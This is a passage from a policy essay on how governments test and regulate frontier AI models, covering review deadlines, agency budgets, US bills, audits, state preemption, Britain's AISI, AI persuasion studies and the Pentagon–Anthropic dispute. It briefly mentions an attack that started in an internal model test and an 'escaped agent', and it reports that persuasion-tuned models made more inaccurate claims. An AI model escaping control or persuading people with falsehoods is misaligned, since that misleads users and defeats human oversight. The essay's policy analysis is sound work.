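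The federation's second proposal, which needs no new institution, is for NIST to publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early. The criteria would be based on the function each organisation performs. A water company that was left out could then see why, and officials would find it harder to favour a friend.

### How many models at once

The length of a review affects how many models are under review together. Neil Chilson's count of six releases in three months comes to two a month, and the average number under review is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each model stays:

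models under review = arrivals per month × months per review

| Review window | Calculation | Average number under review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| 60 days | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| 90 days | 2 × 3 | 6 |

Under Gottheimer's bill, an average of two to four models would therefore be under review at once, depending on how often the NSA used its extension. Releases don't arrive evenly, though. If they came at random, a 30-day window would put three or more models under review about 32% of the time (a Poisson distribution with a mean of two), and an agency with staff for only two would then be short of people. Substantial modifications would add to the load, and if each model came back for one more review, all the averages would double.

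However, a longer window doesn't by itself create more work. If each model takes 400 hours of staff time, two models a month take 800 hours a month whether the window is 30 days or 90. The longer window means more models to guard and more companies waiting at once, but it also lets a small team spread the work from a busy month over more time. The sum therefore better supports an argument about the burden on developers than one about overworked testers, unless officials keep testing each model until the last day just because they have the time.

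CAISI is short of money under any of these windows. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* puts its operating budget at $15 million and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that it needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. If CAISI tested 24 models a year, the $15 million would come to $625,000 per model, and the $84 million to $3.5 million. CAISI could spend only part of either amount on tests because it has other duties.

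Staff cost far more than computing in a cyber test. At GPT-6 Astra's cost of $429 per run, twelve runs on AISI's hardest simulated network would cost about $5,100. If we assume an expert costs $300,000 a year with overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 50 of them and leave nothing for building new tests. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute adds that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government, so a larger budget wouldn't immediately solve the staffing problem.

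Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. In June, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have put CAISI into statute with $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no such money for CAISI. The fees in the FRONTIER Act cover only the cost of registering developers. Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA do the tests, so CAISI's shortage of money matters most for plans like Cantwell's that rely on NIST.

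### When the tester is late

Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could release its model if the government failed to finish the review by the deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, nobody had told its customers how long the government might take. A fixed deadline also gives officials a reason to start with the most serious risks.

The drawback is that a dangerous model could go on sale because a few testers were ill. Congress could also defeat the law without repealing it, by cutting the budget. Officials who feared missing the deadline might issue a long list of recommendations on day 29, and the developer would generally have to carry these out before release.

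Still, automatic release is better than automatic refusal for most models, because refusal would give the agency no reason to hurry. Thirty days should be enough for a prepared tester. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, on a network that had taken five months to build. The law therefore has to provide money for tests well before any given model arrives.

Two additions would make the deadline safer. The testing period should start only when the developer has handed over everything the rules require, including a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Otherwise, a slow developer could use up the testers' time. If the time runs out, the agency should have to say publicly that it did not finish testing, so that customers know not to treat the release as an endorsement and Congress can see what the agency achieved with its budget.

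### Who can stop a release

Gottheimer's bill amounts to approval regulation with a time limit, since a developer generally can't release a model until it has done what the NSA recommends. It has the usual advantages of approval where harm would be irreversible, but a duty to follow recommendations gives the agency a lot of power unless the law limits what it may recommend. A company would find an instruction to make the model "safer" harder to dispute than an instruction to fix a particular fault, especially if the reasons are secret.

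Under the FRONTIER Act, models go on sale without permission, and the Secretary of Commerce can intervene if one presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, by certain routes such as a cyberattack. The procedure goes like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order suspending or restricting the model, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
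2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings of fact. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Every order must describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. The secretary has to publish final orders, with redactions, and send Congress every order within three days.

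Anthropic would have been better off under the bill in June 2026, when it received only verbal evidence against Claude Fable 5 and no clear way to satisfy the government. The bill would have required the government to put the evidence, and what Anthropic had to do, in writing. Anthropic might still have had no independent judge, because the controls lasted 18 days and the hearing could take 30, the secretary's own department would conduct the hearing, and courts generally couldn't review a provisional order. The secretary also wouldn't have to publish a provisional order. Allowing a judge to examine the order within a week or so, in private if necessary, could fix much of this.

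The procedure would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to Trahan's office. This clause is a response to the improvised export controls of June. An administration could still avoid the procedure by claiming a different reason, such as ordinary trade policy, so the clause would help most if courts looked closely at the real motive.

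Defying an order carries substantial penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations are crimes. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day, the maximum fine for one violation would take almost a fifth of daily revenue. The ordinary fine for breaking the bill's reporting rules, $1 million a day, would cost it less than 2%.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the government would intervene later still, after an incident. Developers would have to be able to slow down or stop their systems, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Requiring a working off switch is sensible for closed models but does little about open-weight ones.

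As written, the kill switch bill probably doesn't address the attack on Hugging Face, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says it does. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside "structured testing" and involves a system the company offers to others. The attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Gottheimer's review would probably have missed it too, because it is tied to release. The FRONTIER Act would cover this kind of attack better, because it includes internal use and would require a developer to report a loss of control within 72 hours.

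### Doing without a state test

Illinois has chosen private auditors. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies, a government relations firm. An auditor can look at things no model test covers, such as who may copy the parameters or whether managers overrule the safety staff. Private firms can also hire faster than a government can.

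The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of private check. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. A company could pass this audit with a weak plan, so very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and the company's precautions are good enough, and to report at least every six months. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first.

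The developer would still choose and pay the verifier. The bill tries to limit this conflict of interest by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and by having officials revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected and it had not raised the problem. It also shields verifiers from lawsuits after a catastrophe, except over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without this shield, firms might be unable to get insurance, and the market might never form. But the shield leaves the threat of losing the licence as almost the only incentive for verifiers to be rigorous, and officials may hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three verifiers exist.

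The standard these verifiers would apply is the bill's weakest part. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is ten expected deaths, and a developer whose model speeds up drug research could easily claim to save more lives. The model would pass, even though the people at risk might never use it and had not agreed to the risk. A limit on the probability of disaster would be harder to argue away, but only if someone could measure that probability.

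The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the more practical objection that proposals of this sort depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist, and that they compress "a multi-year build into single sentences". The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by giving very large developers at least a year to comply after officials license the first verifier that has capacity to take on a client. But if no applicant qualifies for a license, the duty never takes effect.

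Evaluators could also work inside the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic would provide desks, badges and laptops, and Sam Altman quickly committed OpenAI to having such evaluators, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. An evaluator who is there every day can watch a model during training and might notice an escaped agent before the victim does.

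Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to adopt the staff's view of the risks. A company that has invited evaluators in can also ask them to leave. A law could strengthen the arrangement by giving evaluators a right to stay, a fixed term and a duty to report serious faults to the government. They would then resemble the resident examiners at some large banks.

The White House accord of 29 September also relies on voluntary checks. It was quick to arrange, and its 31 December deadline for appointing an external auditor makes it easy to see in January which companies have kept their word. But a signatory that doesn't appoint an auditor breaks no law, and Meta, which had stayed out of CAISI's testing agreements, could sign without accepting a government test. Private checks of all these kinds help examine how a company behaves, but they don't supply the secret knowledge that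 justified state testing.

### State laws and a federal law

A federal law may add new protections but also remove existing state ones. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the act's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy.

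Companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most. His group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. His point about small businesses is weaker for laws on frontier models, which mostly apply to companies that can afford lawyers.

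Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, thinks states should be free to experiment. His own frontier bill would have required published safety plans and incident reports, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). At a debate on 1 December, he attacked a federal proposal to override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The three-year limit comes from the June draft.

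On 19 November Trahan released a new summary under which the federal law would set a minimum standard and states could keep stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. It is unclear, for example, whether an annual audit of every frontier developer would protect people better than a six-monthly assessment of only the largest. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready (its statement appears on Capitol Releases). Without this, Illinois could lose its audits a year or more before the federal ones begin.

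Testing and disclosure should probably be handled differently. National security tests should be federal, because fifty states can't each get early access to a model and keep it secure, and they don't have the classified knowledge the tests require. Disclosure takes less work to repeat, since a developer that writes one thorough report for the strictest state can send the same report to the others.

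### Britain

Britain has a state testing body, AISI, but no statute behind its testing. By September 2026 the government had listed no frontier AI bill, and AISI still depended on agreements with companies. There is a case for keeping testing voluntary, because compulsion might damage developers' goodwill towards AISI, and a law written now might lock in definitions that are out of date within a year. The US government could also treat a British law as a burden on American companies, which CAISI has a formal duty to guard against.

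A British bill could differ from the American ones. It could establish AISI in law, specify what developers selling in Britain must provide and how long before launch, and let the company decide whether to release the model. Testing would be compulsory, but it would not block market access as long as the developer handed the model over on time. The bill could also require AISI to publish the limits of each test, whether or not ministers liked the result.

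Such a law couldn't apply to a model that the US government kept within the United States, but it would help with a developer that sells in Britain and prefers not to cooperate. No company has openly taken that position with AISI, so this is a good time to agree on the rules, before ministers have a particular company and a frightening model in mind.

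## Choosing tools to defend democratic values

In Munich, Kyle named the values he wanted to protect as "freedom, openness, and opportunity". No government would admit to opposing these, so they don't help an official decide whether a particular policy is good for democracy. Four narrower aims are easier to check:

- **Fair elections.** Voters can find out who is trying to influence them, and every party follows the same rules.
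- **Free speech.** Nobody needs official approval for an opinion, and critics of the government don't lose their livelihoods over it.
- **Equal treatment under law.** An official decision about someone would be the same if that person were of another race, sex or party.
- **Limits on concentrated power.** No official or company can make a decision that affects everybody in secret and without appeal.

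These aims often conflict. A ban on fake videos of candidates may make an election fairer, but it can also prohibit satire. A government that helps its AI companies stay ahead of China's also makes those companies more powerful at home. Kyle's "openness" has the same problem, since publishing a model's parameters lets anyone study it but also remove its safeguards.

Most threats to democracy depend on what people do with a model, so testing is only a small part of the answer.

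| Threat | Tool, with an example | Evidence that it works | Cost to liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion by AI | Research; disclosure rules in the EU and Britain | Good on how models persuade; weak on labels | Some loss of anonymity |
| Deepfakes and abusive images | Criminal law, such as the US Take It Down Act | Little so far | Low for sexual images, high for political satire |
| Surveillance and manipulation by the state | The EU's prohibited practices; the Council of Europe's AI convention | Little, with large exemptions | Low, though police lose some methods |
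| Models that follow an authoritarian state's line | Procurement bans; tests for censorship | Tests can detect it | Officials could turn the same tests on opinions at home |
| Loss of technical leadership | Chip export controls, public computing, alliances | Some delay to rivals, hard to measure | Limits on trade and research |

### Political persuasion

AISI's researchers and their university colleagues have produced some of the best evidence on AI persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in the journal *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for one side. On average, participants moved 9.4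 points further towards that side than a control group that had no such conversation.

Personal information about the listener added less than half a point to a model's persuasive effect, although many people expect it to make AI persuasion dangerous. Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point gap between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. Models persuaded best when they made many factual claims. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose the most promising of its possible replies. This made it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a government could not contain AI political persuasion by controlling only frontier models.

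The most persuasive models were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model tuned in every way for persuasion would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But inaccuracy doesn't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

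*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June and since revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants that compared AI with human persuaders, including experts. All the conversations were typed, so neither the AI nor the human persuaders could see the person they were trying to persuade. AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 5.6 more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament. It also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

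The AI still outperformed the debaters after they were coached with it. They matched it only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. That limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. In a test with real money, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

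In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who replied about their political opinions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had nearly disappeared. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

None of this shows that AI can swing an election. The experiments measured agreement with policy statements, and a 1.9-point shift on a 100-point scale does not mean that 1.9% of people will vote differently. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI shifted voters' preferences, but preferences in a study are not the same as votes. Participants were also paid for their time, while most voters would stop long before the 14 minutes that a typical conversation lasted. In a real campaign, both sides would also have AI.

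Small effects could still matter in a very close race. Suppose a campaign in a state with 6 million voters gets 5% of them into such a conversation, and 2% of those people change their vote. That is 6,000 votes, or 0.1% of the state's voters. It would make no difference in most elections, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Both percentages are invented, and nobody has good evidence for either.

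Disclosure rules are the lightest legal remedy. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. Since November 2023 British law has required most online campaign material to carry the name of whoever is behind it. Labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in earlier research reviewed by Hackenburg and colleagues, so disclosure may not make voters more sceptical, as is hoped. The rules are still useful because journalists and rival parties can find out who is responsible, but they can also drive away lawful speech. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU in 2025 when new transparency rules took effect, which probably hurt small campaigns more than famous politicians.

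It would be safer for independent researchers to publish how often each company's model gets political facts wrong than to require by law that AI argue only with accurate claims. Such a law would address the worst finding in this research, but officials would have to rule on the truth of political arguments, and the party in power would appoint many of those officials. Participants in the expert study could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so they would need the published error rates.

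### Deepfakes and abusive images

A fake sexual image harms its victim even if nobody believes it is real, so a label doesn't solve the problem. Criminal law suits this case better. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

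It is too early to know how well this works. Kyle said that reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year, and he described plans to outlaw owning AI tools designed to produce it. A ban on the tools lets police act before anyone has shared an image, but it won't reach an anonymous user in another country who runs an open-weight model at home. The 48-hour deadline is the main risk to liberty, because a platform that can't check a complaint in time may delete a lawful picture to be safe.

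Political deepfakes are harder to ban because the law has to separate deception from parody. California passed a law restricting deceptive AI content about elections, and a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. A federal judge struck the law down in 2025 for violating free speech. Existing laws on fraud and defamation are a better starting point, since they require proof of harm. The criminals who posed as bank officials on a video call, for example, committed fraud regardless of the tool they used.

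### Surveillance and manipulation by the state

Democratic governments can also misuse AI. The EU's AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated areas of life. It also bans harmful manipulation, building facial recognition databases by scraping photos from the internet, and predicting from personality alone that someone will commit a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a short list of serious purposes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

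The bans take little freedom from ordinary people, but they have gaps. They don't apply to military, defence or national security uses, where a government would be most tempted by mass surveillance. A ban on live facial recognition also doesn't stop police from identifying people in recorded video later. In 2025 Hungary's government used the same law to ban Budapest's Pride march and to give police wider powers to use facial recognition against minor offences. Critics said that this broke the AI Act, but a long legal dispute in Brussels does little to help a protester who fears being fined months after the march.

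The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign. Countries that ratify it must protect human rights, the rule of law and the integrity of democratic processes when they use AI. However, the treaty lets them exempt national security, excludes national defence and gives each country a lot of freedom in how it regulates private companies. It also has no court of its own. The treaty is useful to a citizen or judge who wants a standard to cite, but it probably won't restrain a government determined to ignore it.

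### Models that follow another state's line

China requires political conformity of its chatbots, and this can also affect the answers that users in other countries get. A German student who asks a Chinese model about the Tiananmen Square massacre may get the answer that officials in Beijing prefer.

Testers can measure this by asking models the same political questions in several languages and comparing the answers. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. That finding is useful to a ministry choosing a model to summarise foreign news. But CAISI chose which narratives to count, and a fair test would also include questions for American models about subjects that embarrass the US government.

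Governments can act on such results through procurement rules without restricting what anyone else may read. Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government devices in February 2025, mainly on security grounds, but Australians can still use it on their own devices. A ban on private use would do more to keep out propaganda, but it would also copy the censorship that the government objects to. It might not work, because people can download the model's parameters and run it themselves.

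### Keeping technical leadership

Kyle wanted democratic countries to stay ahead in AI. The argument for this is that whoever builds the best models sets their defaults, sells them to everyone else and gains military advantages. This is plausible, but the lead belongs mostly to a few American companies, so that lead supports democracy only if those companies and their government behave well.

The main tool against rivals is export controls on the chips that developers use to train models. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was, which is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. They have not stopped those developers from releasing strong open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones. The government can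 also easily trade the controls away for revenue, which does not reduce any threat the chips pose to democracy. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue.

Publicly funded computing strengthens a country without restricting anyone. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025 and gives researchers computing time they could not otherwise afford. University researchers can use it to check companies' claims and do research that has no commercial payoff. It won't produce a rival to the largest companies' models, which need far more computing power, and a government that promised one would waste a lot of money trying to build it.

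Allied countries that can't afford everything on their own can share tests, chips and secret information, but this works only as far as they trust one another. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to hold models back from British testers, so one democracy was limiting what another could learn about AI. Smaller allies therefore have reason to keep some ability to test models themselves, even if they never train a frontier model.

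### Officials who choose partners and content

Each of these tools gives officials power they could use against their opponents. The clearest American example is early access to new models. The Center for American Progress points out that, because the rules are secret, the administration could make the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The Republicans could then use a better model to find weaknesses in their own computer systems or improve their campaign messages while the Democrats waited for access.

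There is no evidence that this has happened. A party committee also fits badly with the June order's focus on critical infrastructure. But nobody outside the process can check who was chosen or why. A rule giving both parties access at the same time would be easy to write. Publishing the list of partners would also let people notice if companies that had given money to the president kept appearing on it.

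Officials could also ask for changes to what a model says. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) imagines a government that reviews models before release. It first asks a company to show that its model won't help build a cyber weapon, and a later administration asks the company to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy. The company has a strong reason to give way because it has a finished product that isn't yet earning revenue. Loesel cites China's registration system as a warning. The comparison has limits because American companies can sue and American newspapers can report the demand, though those protections work only if somebody finds out about it.

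Loesel would keep CAISI's voluntary testing instead. That was reasonable advice in May, but the release of GPT-5.6 later waited on officials who had no formal power to approve it. Limiting the subjects a review can cover is safer than relying on it being voluntary. A reviewer whose written remit covers only hacking and weapons has no grounds to ask about a model's opinion of a tax cut, whether the review is voluntary or compulsory.

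Governments can also influence content through what they buy. In July 2025 Trump signed an order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a harmful ideology. A government may choose what it buys, and a tax office has good reason to avoid a chatbot that lectures people about politics. But the order bases its idea of neutrality on one side's complaint about the other. An order from a Democratic president that named only conservative ideas would look just as odd.

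The order applies only to federal purchases, which limits its direct effect on speech, but its indirect effect could be larger. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company might prefer to adjust the one everybody uses. Nobody could then tell from the public version which answers the company had changed to please the government. Publishing the exact questions that agencies use to judge neutrality would make such changes easier to spot, as would requiring agencies to ask about politicians of both parties in the same words.

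### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious dispute of this kind began over the terms of the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, insisted on a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two.

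On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military contracts. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that military contractors could not do any business with it.

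The Pentagon then made its designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into a military system through a back door, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people don't fully understand. Its remaining reason was a lack of "trust", which it attributed in the memo largely to Anthropic's comments to the press. At the hearing, Lin had asked whether ending a contract only to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the government's lawyer would not say. She concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech.

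The appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case went on, weighing what MeriTalk quotes as "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a company does, whatever its reasons. Since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the majority reasoned, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would refuse a lawful military one.

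The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a supplier that was honest about its limits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems better suited to a law about sabotage, because a buyer can go elsewhere if it knows a supplier's limits but not if the supplier has hidden a flaw. The majority's reasoning also applies very broadly, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, one of the majority judges called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every company's model, so it is no reason to single out Anthropic's.

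AISI and CAISI find weaknesses in safeguards and encourage companies to fix them, often by training the model to refuse more reliably. Under the majority's reading, another part of the government could count those refusals as evidence of a supply chain risk. A company might then prefer weaker safeguards, or say less about the ones it has.

The practical effect is narrower than Hegseth first announced. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the September ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department also said in the California case that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. But a contractor that read only Hegseth's statement might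 already have cancelled its Anthropic account, and the later concession in court doesn't reverse that cancellation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach any contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed similar rulings (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

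Both sides can claim to be defending democracy. The Pentagon can say that voters elect a president, not Anthropic's chief executive, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the army uses a lawful tool. Anthropic answers that the law is out of date because AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". Both points are fair, and Congress should settle the dispute by deciding what surveillance the law allows. Until it does, the Pentagon has the right to buy from a supplier whose terms it prefers, as Lin accepted. Punishing Anthropic's business with unrelated customers was different, because it warned every other AI company that disagreeing in public could bring similar punishment.

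### Free speech and orders made in advance

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning an official order that stops someone from speaking or publishing before they do so. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said this would harm national security. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof, that any ban before a court hearing must be brief, and that a judge must decide quickly.

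Courts have not settled whether these rules protect AI models. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish encryption code, and the government said he needed an export licence. An appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A developer who publishes a model's parameters could make a similar but weaker argument, because people can learn how code works by reading it, but nobody can learn much from reading billions of numbers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

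If courts do extend the protection to models, some proposals before Congress would need changes. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders, which courts generally couldn't review, would be hard to defend under *Freedman*. Congress could give the developer an early hearing before a judge and base the orders only on a measured ability, such as breaking into networks, not on the opinions a model expresses. Courts usually give the government more leeway when a rule doesn't depend on the message being expressed.

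Testing by itself raises few of these problems because it leaves the developer free to publish. An informal request can still raise them if it is backed by a threat. In a 2024 case about the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure companies into punishing a speaker on the government's behalf. Lin relied on that case in her ruling for Anthropic.

### Should AISI test for bias and political content?

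Kyle's decision to leave free speech and bias out of AISI's work protects the institute. Companies can share a model without worrying that a minister will use the test results to complain about its politics. A new government has less reason to replace the staff. AISI's findings on hacking are also more believable if its staff don't have to judge what speech is offensive. The American order on "woke AI" shows how quickly a party can make a definition of bias part of its programme.

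The exclusion also means that no examiner with early access to the models checks for some democratic harms. A model might summarise one party's policies less accurately than another's, or give worse legal advice to people with foreign names. A developer could quietly change which political positions its model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give the companies that supply persuasive AI more influence than the campaigns that use it. British regulators can act on discrimination once a bank or a council uses such a model, but they usually see the model only after release and may not know how it works.

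The Institute for Security and Technology found the same gap in an OpenAI proposal, which defined safety almost entirely in terms of catastrophes. The institute called this focus defensible, because catastrophes are the worst harms, and also convenient for developers, because most of the rules they have to spend money to follow concern discrimination and privacy. AISI's focus is somewhat broader, since it covers crime and has included persuasion.

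The persuasion studies suggest that AISI can measure political behaviour without breaking Kyle's rule, as long as it does not decide which opinions a model may express. AISI's researchers measured how far models changed people's minds on hundreds of political questions, from both left and right, without saying which answers were correct. They also checked the accuracy of the models' claims. They could do this with little political trouble because nobody's right to sell a model depended on the result.

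The remaining work would be better placed outside AISI, with universities or a body that answers to Parliament instead of a minister. It needs much less secrecy than research on weapons. Questions about topics such as immigration policy don't help anyone carry out an attack, so the testers could publish every question, answer and scoring method. People who thought the test was biased could then run their own. Such a body would lack access to models before release, but AISI could ask developers to include it in their agreements. Developers could refuse without legal penalty, but the public would know that they had refused.
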